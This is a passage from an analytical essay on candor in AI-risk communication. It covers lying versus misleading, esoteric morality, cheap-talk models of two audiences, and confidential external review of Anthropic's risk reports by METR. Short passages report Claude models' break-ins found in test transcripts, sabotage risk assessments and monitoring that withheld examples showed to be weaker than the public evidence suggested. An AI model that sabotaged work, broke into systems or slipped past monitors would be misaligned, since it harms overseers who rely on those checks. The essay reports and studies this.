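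Suppose Ruth, the fictional safety researcher, privately thinks every lab should stop building more powerful models but expects that no government will force the labs to stop. She could tell a Senate hearing any of the following.

| What Ruth says | What she is doing | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "I think the labs should carry on." | Lying | She believes the opposite |
| "I think no lab should carry on without strict rules." | Misleading | It is true, since she thinks no lab should carry on at all, but senators will infer that strict rules would satisfy her |
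| "I think the labs should publish their test results." | Keeping silent about stopping | It is true, and suggests little about whether they should stop |

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners draw a false conclusion from a true sentence. They assume a speaker is giving as much relevant information as the conversation needs. The senators reason that if Ruth wanted the labs to stop altogether, she would have said so instead of asking for strict rules.

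Leahy and Alfour's definition of lying is broader than the traditional one, because a speaker can lie without saying anything she believes is false or intending to deceive. It covers Ruth's sentence about strict rules, and it can also cover her sentence about test results, depending on where she says it. Most of the audience on a panel called "Should the labs stop?" would infer her opinion on stopping from that sentence, though nobody would at a hearing on test results.

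This definition is too broad. Filan pointed out that he takes an iron supplement once a week and doesn't usually mention it, so people predictably assume that he doesn't take one, yet nobody would call him a liar. The definition needs at least the condition that the listener could reasonably expect to be told. Eric Neyman, a researcher at Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC), objected instead to the word "lying", which he thought tied ordinary reticence to much worse behavior. He also thought that accusing people of bad faith without strong evidence makes it almost impossible to go on discussing anything with them.

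Someone can also honestly campaign for a second-best policy. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay appeared under the names Leahy and Gabe, gave the example of a person who wants a $20 minimum wage but campaigns for $15 because it could pass. This is honest unless she denies wanting $20. The commenter thought "mislead" described what the essay was about better than "lie".

But misleading someone can be as wrong as lying to them. The philosopher Jennifer Saul imagines a cook who wants to kill a guest with a severe peanut allergy and has used peanut oil in the meal. When the guest asks whether it contains peanuts, the cook truthfully answers that he didn't put any in. He hasn't lied, but he is no better than if he had. So when the danger is grave and the listener is relying on the answer, Leahy and Alfour can be right to object even if "lying" is the wrong word.

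Real cases are harder to judge than Ruth's. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Gary Peters asked witnesses about apocalyptic risks from AI and how soon they might matter. Jason Matheny, who led the research organisation RAND, answered "I don't know" and went on to discuss policies that would help either way. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, cited this as an example of an expert not giving his real view when asked directly. Arthur Conmy thought the question had been about timing, so Matheny was only saying he didn't know when the risks might matter. Ben Pace checked the recording and found that two earlier witnesses had played down the apocalyptic risks and that Matheny hadn't contradicted them. Pace called this hiding rather than lying. But all three were guessing at what Matheny believed, and if he was unsure, his answer was accurate.

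### Whether the people accused had hidden anything

Leahy and Alfour's main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which a developer promises to test its models for dangerous abilities and to add protections or pause if the models reach certain thresholds. They wrote that many safety researchers praised these policies while privately believing that a saner world would already have stopped development, and that continuing meant a more than 10% chance of everyone dying. They accused Paul Christiano, whose organisation had promoted the policies, of "the loudest silence".

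Christiano replied that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He said he often pointed out that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk, usually adding that this would be costly and politically difficult and would probably need clearer evidence of danger. Neyman mentioned a truck that had been circling London's Parliament Square, playing a video in which Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20% and of doom overall at 50%. Control AI, the group that hired the truck, could hardly have played that video if Christiano had been hiding his fears. The group opposed responsible scaling policies, and its director also worked at Conjecture, Leahy and Alfour's start-up. The group's website had not named him until that month.

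Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, argued that the essay misdescribed what its targets believed. He said many of them thought that measures short of a pause could bring the risk below 10%. He put the chance of doom at roughly 35% overall, but less than 5% if a regulator required well-implemented scaling policies. Someone with those beliefs can campaign for scaling policies without hiding anything. Greenblatt disclosed that he was friendly with many of the people criticised, and he agreed with Leahy and Alfour that labs should state their views on risk clearly. Hubinger added that Amodei had publicly given his p(doom), and that the heads of the leading labs had signed a 2023 statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority.

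These replies answer the charge that Christiano concealed the danger, but they don't settle the wider charge, because Leahy and Alfour quoted no private remarks to compare with public ones. *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue between Habryka and OliviaJ prompted by the essay, provides better evidence because OliviaJ admitted to the habit. OliviaJ, a former Conjecture employee who had moved to Washington, described often being tempted to mention extinction only briefly before the conversation turned to terrorists and foreign adversaries, which took less explaining. OliviaJ accepted that people in AI policy were "systematically misleading people about how worried we are", partly through tone, since talk of balancing innovation and safety can be accurate without sounding like it comes from someone who thinks everyone might die.

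Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind made a similar admission in the discussion of Bagiński and Buteau's post. In media appearances he says only true things but avoids some topics, and he acknowledged that people who assumed he was speaking his mind fully could draw incorrect conclusions. He considered this a real drawback, but an acceptable one. He thought audiences should expect anyone who represents a large company to hold something back.

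That would be a good defence if audiences expected it. A journalist probably does, but a viewer who watches a safety researcher calmly discuss technical problems for two hours may well conclude that the researcher thinks the situation is under control.

### How silence makes other people look extreme

Leahy and Alfour complained that people kept telling them they were a minority, because others who agreed with them wouldn't say so. Some of their colleagues felt trapped by the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can express in politics without seeming unreasonable. Leahy and Alfour told them, "YOU ARE the Overton window".

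The effect could be large. Suppose 60 out of 100 experts privately want AI development to stop, but only five of them say so, while all 40 who disagree speak freely. A lawmaker who counts only those who speak will conclude that 11% of experts (five of 45) want a stop, when the true figure is 60%. Each of the 55 silent experts can then cite that 11% as a reason to stay silent. Bagiński and Buteau add that labs can't agree to stop together unless each knows that the others would be willing, so silence also makes joint action harder.

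All this depends on how many people privately agree, which nobody in these debates has measured. Some lab employees agreed when asked. One who worked on improving models at Anthropic commented on Bagiński and Buteau's post that a worldwide moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement, and later put his confidence in this at about 70%. He said he regularly told colleagues such things without much social penalty. But an OpenAI employee opposed a pause and said there was only a tiny chance that superintelligence would kill or disempower people in the next few decades. Nanda thought that a ban was politically unrealistic and that plans short of one could work. If people like these two stayed silent, they would not be hiding a wish to stop.

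Nanda also doubted that speaking out would achieve much. He would be shocked if more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, could be persuaded to call for a shutdown, and he expected those who did to lose influence inside their companies. Soares replied that even 12 respected people at one lab could change what their colleagues felt able to say. Both effects seem likely if the labs' leaders notice such statements, so a researcher has to weigh losing some influence over her employer against gaining some over everyone else.

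Employers partly decide whether their staff can say in public what they say in private. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a former OpenAI employee describes policy, communications and legal staff searching papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Nanda thought that a researcher who repeatedly made inflammatory remarks on podcasts would first lose permission to give interviews, and could be fired for giving them anyway. Outsiders therefore can't assume that an employee who stays silent is cowardly or agrees with the company.

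Bagiński and Buteau wanted outsiders to apply pressure in the other direction by praising lab employees who speak out and being "deeply skeptical" of the motives of those who don't. They stressed that they weren't asking anyone to endorse a view they didn't hold. Even so, this norm could encourage preference falsification. If a researcher's friends respect her more for saying that the race should stop, the public learns less about what she believes when she says it.

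### How lawmakers respond to plain speech

Soares's best-known evidence comes from a dinner with an elected official. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest thing any of them said was that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries. He feared that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and thought the process might start in as little as three years.

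Soares also counted the reactions to his book. He thought he and his co-author had approached seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave qualified praise and one had no time. But most of the elected officials they asked declined to comment. Some praised the book privately, but no member of Congress would endorse it in public.

The same events can support either side. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024. One of its drafters told Soares that a slightly weaker bill might have survived. Soares thought the bill had failed to convey the danger, because people who expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports. He conceded that the veto was consistent with both views. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, thought a stronger bill would have been less likely to pass. He attributed the new openness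 in Washington almost entirely to improvements in AI rather than to anyone's courage.

The largest set of figures comes from ControlAI, the group behind the truck. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports that one in three of the British lawmakers she met gave public backing to ControlAI's campaign, which describes AI as an extinction risk and calls for regulation of the most advanced systems. People had told the group that no lawmaker would sign anything so strongly worded. Because politicians are polite, she judged the meetings by what lawmakers did afterwards, not their compliments. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026) counts 125 signatories within sixteen months, as well as two debates in the House of Lords.

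These results make it hard to argue that blunt talk of extinction always ends a politician's interest. They don't show that bluntness works better than caution, because García Martínez had no comparison group, and lawmakers who accept a briefing on AI risk are probably more receptive than those who decline. Signing a statement is also a fairly small step for a politician. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) presents the group's approach as a success, but a commenter objected that signatures from 35 members of Parliament were not good evidence of that. The figures also come from an interested party. Alfour advises ControlAI, and Leahy now leads its American work, according to ControlAI.

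García Martínez was also less blunt than Soares's advice might suggest. She showed lawmakers the 2023 statement and let them read the names of the Nobel laureates and company heads who had signed it. She advised against opening with "AI poses an extinction risk", because a lawmaker would ask why he should believe her. Her success depended on the signatories having already spoken publicly, which supports the claim that each person's candor makes the next person's easier.

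The evidence on the other side is just as thin. OliviaJ had heard secondhand of one person whose congressional office took them less seriously after they brought up extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) points out that AI laws have stalled or weakened in the United States, Britain and the European Union despite years of warnings about catastrophe. The warnings may have put lawmakers off, but industry lobbying could also explain this.

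The replies to Coxon's resignation in September 2026 gave politicians unusually blunt statements from inside the labs. According to Common Dreams, Senator Bernie Sanders cited the builders' own admissions and promised a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. But Sanders had been warning about AI for some time, so his response is weak evidence of how blunt statements affect lawmakers who weren't already worried. A better test would randomly assign similar groups of lawmakers to a blunt or a cautious briefing and compare what they did over the following year.

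### What the position does not demand

Soares uses "courage" to mean naming the real problem, which doesn't require being rude or certain. He would be happy with "you don't have to agree with me, Mr. Senator", followed by a plain statement of the speaker's view and an offer to work together where their interests overlap. He objects when someone who mainly fears superintelligence tells the senator only that terrorists might use AI to make bioweapons. Researchers don't have to share Soares's pessimism, and one who thinks the risk is 1% should say so.

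Bagiński and Buteau don't ask employees to resign, or even to stop trying to win the race. An employee can say that she would prefer all the labs to stop, and that she will keep working at hers until they do. She can also support modest laws, as long as she doesn't present them as all she wants.

The position also allows some secrecy. Leahy and Alfour ask people to state their true beliefs about grave matters, not to publish everything they know, so a lab can still give the public less detail, for example by withholding dangerous prompts. OliviaJ disliked requests to avoid the media when the reason was fear of looking foolish, but leaned towards accepting requests to stay quiet when the fear was that publicity would lead governments to speed up AI development.

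## The case for speaking differently to different audiences

People who adjust what they say about AI risk to suit the listener usually defend the practice by its results. Few defend lying. They think a researcher can reduce the danger more by choosing her words, what she asks for and when she speaks than by telling everyone everything.

### What tailoring might achieve

A researcher who keeps her employer's trust may be able to change what it does. Neel Nanda argued this against Soares in the discussion of Bagiński and Buteau's post. In his view, a big company is a collection of groups that barely coordinate, and an insider learns which ones she can influence, such as the engineers who choose training methods or the few executives who will make high-stakes decisions. A public dispute could lead those executives to see safety researchers in general as troublemakers. He suggested that a researcher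 who wants her colleagues to worry more should write an internal memo and get people talking about it. Soares agreed that earnest attempts to change a lab's culture from inside were probably worth more than public statements for someone with a low profile.

But she has to say internally what she leaves out in public. If she softens her views in both interviews and meetings to protect her influence, she never uses it. A former OpenAI employee in the same discussion recalled being vaguely afraid to speak publicly while at the company, even when they didn't much mind whether they stayed or left. They had once favoured working quietly from within, but had come to think it achieved little in the long run, because nearly everyone watches what others say instead of acting on their own beliefs.

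Tailoring may also help a campaigner get something passed. Suppose a law that makes labs report accidents would cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point and has a 50% chance of passing, while a moratorium would cut it by eight points and has a 3% chance. Campaigning for the reporting law then reduces the risk by 0.5 points on average, and campaigning for the moratorium by 0.24. The moratorium is the better choice only if its chance of passing is above 6.25%. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the two campaigns affect each other. A loud demand for a moratorium could make the reporting law look moderate, or it could make everyone who worries about AI look extreme. The calculation also only helps a campaigner choose what to ask for, and gives her no reason to hide what she would prefer.

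Specialists and the public can also interpret the same number differently. Axios described AI researchers as speaking a "probabilistic dialect". Inside a lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside hear it as passengers would hear Boeing give a 10% chance of a crash. A researcher who repeats on television a figure she uses with colleagues may therefore make her estimate seem more precise than it is.

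This is a good reason to explain where the number comes from, but not to leave it out. Suppose she thinks the true chance is either 1% or 19%, and can't say which is more likely. Her overall estimate is then 10%. Anyone deciding whether to accept the risk should use that figure, however unsure she feels, so the public's alarm may be the more sensible reaction.

Finally, a warning can work as an advertisement. Generals and investors who hear that AI could overpower humanity also hear that it is powerful, and they may want it sooner. President Trump responded to the September 2026 warnings by saying that he was worried about losing the AI race, not about extinction, according to IT之家's *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026), a Chinese news report. His answer fits the argument, though he might have said the same without the warnings. The argument was also stronger ten years ago. By September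 2026, some investors thought Anthropic could be worth $2 trillion, so they already believed that AI was powerful.

### Sidgwick's argument for secrecy

All these arguments judge a statement by its effects. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian who thought the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, worked out where that can lead. In *Methods of Ethics* (1907), he observed that common sense doesn't seem to require people always to tell the truth. It also doesn't settle whether they must avoid only the false beliefs their words directly produce, or also those that listeners immediately infer.

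Sidgwick also noticed that an act does good or harm partly through the example it sets. Breaking a useful rule may help on one occasion, but people who hear about it may start breaking the rule when they shouldn't. If nobody hears about it, only the benefit remains. In a passage from *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, a short set of extracts, he concluded that it may be right to do and privately recommend "what it would not be right to advocate openly", and to teach some people what it would be wrong to teach others. He realised that this doctrine could itself do harm if widely known, and decided that it "should itself be kept comparatively secret".

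On this reasoning, a secret exception is worth making when *B* > *pD*, where *B* is its benefit, *p* is the chance of exposure, and *D* is the damage exposure would do. If the benefit is 10 and the damage is 100, the chance of exposure has to be below 10%.

Philosophers call this view esoteric morality. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended it in *Secrecy in consequentialism*. In one of their examples, a general spares a deserter from life imprisonment because the man has two small children, and orders the few people who know to keep quiet. If every soldier learned that fathers could desert without punishment, the army would fight less well. As long as they don't find out, the family benefits and the army loses nothing.

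Another of their examples is closer to the AI case. They think well-off people should give the poor everything they can spare, but they worry that saying so publicly might make people cynical about morality altogether. Asking for 10% of income might raise more money. The podcaster Joe Walker asked Singer about this in an interview excerpted in *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*. Singer agreed that recommending 10% is esoteric morality if the factual assumption is right. But he would tell anyone who asked "why not 20%?" that giving more would be better. His secrecy is therefore quite mild, since anyone who asks can learn what he thinks.

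Walker then asked why Singer had publicly called for a boycott of meat rather than something more modest. Singer answered that a donation can be any size, whereas freeing the slaves, for example, was a single demand that would end the evil. By this reasoning, a modest request makes sense for AI if each precaution lowers the risk a little, and a demand to stop makes sense if nothing less would work. Safety researchers disagree about which is the case.

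Bernard Williams made the best-known attack on Sidgwick, calling Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism" after the residences of British colonial governors. As Singer explained to Walker, Williams had in mind officials who teach simple rules to the people they govern and quietly exempt themselves. In *The point of view of the universe*, Williams (2009) traced the problem to a gap between the impartial standpoint from which a theorist justifies moral habits and the habits that make people who they are. The comparison fits AI labs well, since their staff would decide how much the public should hear about a danger the labs themselves are creating.

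Singer replied that colonial arrogance is objectionable but that esoteric morality doesn't require it. The general doesn't have to look down on his soldiers. Still, de Lazari-Radek and Singer think openness is better in most cases. Societies work better when people can trust each other to follow shared rules. People who don't know what an elite is doing can't point out its mistakes, and its members easily persuade themselves that what benefits them is best for everyone. This last danger is especially serious at AI labs, where many employees own shares whose value could depend on what the public believes.

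Brad Hooker, whose own theory judges rules by their consequences, defends the opposite view in *Publicity in morality* (2010), holding that moral rules must be suitable for everyone to know and accept. De Lazari-Radek and Singer object that Hooker also lets people break a rule to prevent a disaster, so he must sometimes permit secrecy too. But a researcher could cite the risk of human extinction to excuse hiding almost anything, or just as easily to excuse a leak, so this exception gives people at labs little guidance.

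Cholbi (2020) offers a better reason for openness in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*. He argues that a moral theory has to justify the benefits and burdens it assigns, and that this justification depends heavily on the point of view of the people who receive them, so they have to be able to examine the theory. Cholbi was writing about moral theories, not risk estimates, but the argument carries over fairly easily. The public can't judge whether AI's benefits are worth the danger if the people who know most about the danger understate it.

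Cholbi also distinguishes theories that give people shortcuts from theories on which some people should remain ignorant. A researcher who tells television viewers "this could kill everyone, and we don't know how likely that is" gives them a shortcut, while one who hopes they never find out her estimate wants them to be ignorant.

### A model with one speaker and two audiences

Even a well-meant private statement is useless if the listener has no reason to believe it. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models how a second listener affects whether a statement is credible. A speaker knows which of two states the world is in and makes a claim that nobody can check and that does not itself affect his payoff. Each listener then chooses between two actions, and her best choice depends on the state. The speaker cares about both listeners' choices.

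Suppose the speaker is a lab that knows whether the risk from its new model is high or low. A regulator will choose strict or light rules, and investors will hold back or invest. The table gives invented figures for what the lab gains by telling each listener the truth, with the gain from a successful lie set at 0.

| | Regulator alone | Investors alone | Both, in one public statement |
|---|---|---|---|
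| Risk is high | 3 | −2 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Risk is low | 1 | 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Is the lab believable? | Yes | No | Yes |

A lab might gain from warning a regulator about risk, because strict rules would prevent an accident that could ruin the lab. But investors who heard the same warning would withdraw their money.

A listener can believe the lab only if the lab would tell the truth in both states. The regulator can believe it, because the lab's payoffs from being honest with the regulator, 3 and 1, are both positive. But a lab with a high-risk model would rather tell investors the risk is low and get 0 than be honest and get −2. Investors know this, so they ignore the claim that the risk is low, even when it's true. If the lab has to make one public statement instead, it does better by being honest in both states, so both audiences can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline,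 because the regulator's presence keeps the lab honest with investors.

Suppose investors would react much more harshly, so that −2 becomes −4. When the risk is high, an honest public statement is worth 3 − 4 = −1 to the lab, so it would rather say the risk is low. It would say the same when the risk really is low, so neither audience learns anything. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. In private, the regulator's figures are still 3 and 1, so the lab still tells her the truth. A rule that labs may only speak publicly would therefore leave the regulator knowing less and investors knowing no more.

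This is probably the best argument for letting labs tell officials things they don't tell everyone, but it is narrower than it may seem. It gives labs no reason to tell investors that the risk is low, because investors would have no reason to believe it. It also applies only if investors' reaction would hurt the lab more than an informed regulator would help it. With the original −2, a private briefing would needlessly keep investors uninformed. A lab that asks for confidentiality is in effect claiming that its figure is closer to −4, and it has an obvious reason to exaggerate.

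Sometimes a public statement is credible even though neither audience would believe the lab in private. A lab may want investors to think its model is powerful and the regulator to think it is tame. Suppose honesty about a powerful model gains the lab 3 with investors and loses it 1 with the regulator, while honesty about a tame model loses it 1 with investors and gains it 3 with the regulator. In private, the lab would lie to investors about a tame model and to the regulator about a powerful one, so neither can believe it. In public, honesty gains the lab a net 2 whichever model it has, so both can. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. It is a strong argument against letting the same lab give one pitch to investors and another to officials.

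A speaker may also prefer to be vague even when his audience would believe a clear statement. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who knows which of two employees he will promote. If he tells them, the loser leaves, so he may stay quiet to keep both. By being vague, a lab could keep both researchers who joined because they think the danger is great and investors who think it's small. Ruth's phrase "serious risks that we work on" would suit both groups.

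Experiments give the theory some support. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov had people play such games in a laboratory. Players shared more information in games where, according to the theory, honesty can be believed, and adding a second audience changed what the speaker told the first.

The two-state version may overstate how credible public statements are, because in it, if each listener can believe the speaker in private, both can believe him in public. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, allowed for three types of speaker and found cases where private talk is informative but no public statement is credible. On the other hand, Farrell and Gibbons leave out reputation, which might keep a lab honest in public even when it would benefit from lying in the short term.

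### The reaction in September 2026

The reaction to Coxon, Hubinger and their colleagues is a good test of whether frankness about extinction backfires. Their frankness didn't make people lose interest. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 about 1 million in its first 48 hours.

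Politicians responded quickly too. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" and, as IT之家 reported, spoke on television about legislation on catastrophic risks. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman, wanted the Speaker of the House to call a special session on AI. Reuters reported that growing numbers of lawmakers were asking for new rules (*More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules*, 2026). In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency". Like the signatures ControlAI collected, these responses suggest that talk of extinction doesn't put every politician off, though they risk little by expressing alarm during a week of alarming headlines.

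It is harder to say how much of this was due to frankness. Leike had been frank in 2024, with far less effect. Lichtenberg points out that by September 2026 many Americans were already angry about data centres, with more than 70% opposing one in their area. He also cites an idea from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so we can't judge from the number of views whether people had good reason to believe Coxon.

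The labs gained far more attention than trust. Axios reported that, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, people widely saw Hubinger's post as either a disastrous gaffe or calculated fear marketing. In October, Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" ahead of the share sale and called his comments "panic-inducing", according to Stan's *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (2026).

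The computer scientist Cal Newport was angrier. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he objected that Anthropic's staff were describing their product as something like a weapon of mass destruction, admitting that they might be unable to control it, and carrying on. He didn't believe that agents built on language models could become superintelligent on their own. He thought the real danger came from a narrow class of AI agents that companies equip with hacking tools and leave running unsupervised for days, and that the companies could stop developing these while giving up almost nothing. He welcomed a call to boycott Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products and suggested that Congress act next.

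Newport's essay shows why accepting a company's warning need not make someone trust the company more. He rejected much of the warning and still concluded that the labs were reckless. Someone who accepted all of it could reasonably trust them even less, since the labs would be knowingly taking a one-in-ten chance with everyone's lives. Such distrust hurts a lab that wants customers and goodwill, but it may help a researcher who wants governments to restrain the labs.

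Softer words would not have answered Newport's objection either, because he objected to what the labs were doing. Tailoring would only have kept him from hearing how dangerous their own staff thought it was. Earlier tailoring may even have made the reaction worse. Axios attributed the panic to millions of people discovering that leading researchers routinely discuss the odds of extinction. That discovery would have shocked them less if the labs had said so loudly for years. Measuring how frankness affects trust would require asking the same people, before and after such statements, whether they believe what labs tell them.

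### When the audiences compare notes

The main objection to tailoring is that it assumes each audience never learns what the others were told. Investors watch Senate hearings, officials read X, and employees talk to reporters. Suppose 200 people know what a lab's leaders privately think, and each has an independent 1% chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. In the earlier example of Sidgwick's reasoning, secrecy stopped being worthwhile when the chance of exposure reached 10%.

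Leaks can also undermine the private briefing in Farrell and Gibbons's model. In the version where investors' reaction lowers the lab's payoff by 4, and they would otherwise have kept investing, an honest warning is worth 3 − 4*q* to the lab, where *q* is the chance that investors learn what it told the regulator. This is positive as long as *q* is below 75%, so the briefing can work despite a fair amount of leaking. But if the regulator responds with strict rules that everyone can see, investors can guess what she heard. The lab foresees this and has no reason to tell her the truth. Confidentiality works best when the regulator can act on a warning without revealing it, which she often can't do.

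Sidgwick considered the worry that if people generally allowed themselves to tell untruths, nobody would believe anybody. He replied that this might not happen in a particular case. AI labs would be taking a risk by relying on that reply, because their critics already suspect them of exaggerating the danger, playing it down, or both.

Walker asked Singer for an example of a noble lie that had worked. Walker could only think of failures, such as early pandemic advice that masks didn't protect people, which officials may have given to save masks for medical staff. Singer couldn't name a success offhand either, and gave the case for invading Iraq as another failure. Successful lies may stay hidden, as Walker acknowledged, so these examples don't show how often noble lies fail.

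Some tailoring does no harm when audiences compare what they were told. If a researcher explains her 10% risk estimate to viewers with an analogy and to colleagues with a list of assumptions, each group can read the other version without feeling misled. But if a lab tells a regulator that the risk is high and investors that it is low, neither will have much reason to believe its next statement once the discrepancy leaks.

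## The case for confidential detail with one public conclusion

Some people think a lab should give the public, investors and officials the same conclusion about the risk from its models, but show evidence that would help attackers or competitors only to people who can check it. If these audiences later compare what the lab told them, they will find that some saw more evidence than others but all heard the same conclusion.

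Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends this arrangement. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives outside evaluators deep access and has them publish their conclusions.

These two reasons for secrecy are not equally strong. Hiding a prompt that almost produced instructions for a weapon protects the public, while hiding how a lab trains its models mainly protects its lead over competitors. Hiding training methods may also protect the public if it keeps competitors from speeding up. A reader who sees a blacked-out paragraph can't tell which reason applied.

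### From an internal draft to a public verdict

In 2025 Anthropic tried the whole process on a report about sabotage, meaning harmful actions that its models might take on their own. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), written by four employees, concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Two other employees, including Evan Hubinger, then reviewed the work.

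The next reader was METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without the passages it planned to remove, so METR could see exactly what the public would not see. METR also read the full internal review and questioned staff in writing and in interviews. Anthropic then released its report together with both reviews.

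Later reports went through a similar process. For a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had left out of the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

A reviewer can accept a conclusion without accepting the argument for it. In May 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research. But METR was relying partly on its own tests of the model. It judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, the kind of mistake that is hard to catch without seeing the answers.

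Preparing for an outside reviewer can also make a company check its own records more carefully. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed the three break-ins by Claude models described earlier. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found the fourth in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Its first search had missed those transcripts.

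### METR's review of October 2026

Anthropic's next full risk report appeared in August 2026. It ran to 186 pages and raised the company's rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses several unflattering disclosures in the public version, including that Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behavior during a production run.

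Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the "low" rating with eight main claims. They cover what the models can do, whether the models are misaligned, and whether safeguards would limit the harm if they were.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) for METR after reading Anthropic's internal version. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models still had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

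Anthropic and METR both called the risk low but disagreed about why. Good safeguards may keep the risk low as models improve, but if it is low because the models' capabilities are limited, it will rise as soon as they become more capable. Someone who read only the shared conclusion would not know how long the risk was likely to stay low.

The review is good evidence for letting outsiders read the full text, because without it the public would not have known that the withheld examples reflected worse on the monitoring. It is also evidence that the public version gave readers too favorable an impression of the monitoring, even if Anthropic had sound security reasons for each cut and did not intend to flatter itself.

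Cuts made for security are likely to have this effect often. Suppose a lab has ten examples of a model misbehaving, and its safeguards caught six of them. The lab removes the other four because they would show an attacker what works. Readers now see six successes and no failures, although every sentence left in the report is true. The lab could correct this impression by saying that it removed four examples in which the safeguards failed, which would tell attackers very little.

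Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight, and they based it only on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but they say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they didn't change any of their conclusions while the company reviewed the text.

### An estimate just below two

A second part of the August report covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In public, the company wrote that the effect was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

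Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. This is less than two, so the public statement was accurate as a best estimate. But many readers told "not yet by a factor of 2" would picture something like 1.5, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement left out slightly more than supporting detail, because Anthropic's doubt about whether it had passed two was part of its conclusion.

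METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the main conclusion that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In November METR published its own estimate of the speed-up. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Their main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, and other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The team also relied on evidence it couldn't publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted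 most of the evidence the team found most informative. The company said the redacted material could help other developers move faster.

The public therefore got a conclusion, a wide range of uncertainty and little way to narrow it. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and that METR thought readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". But METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so skeptical readers can at least see where they are taking METR's word.

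### OpenAI's dismissals and staff who speak to evaluators

A reviewer depends on employees as well as documents, because employees know which questions to ask and which files exist. In October 2026, OpenAI and three of its former safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, publicly disagreed about why the company had fired them.

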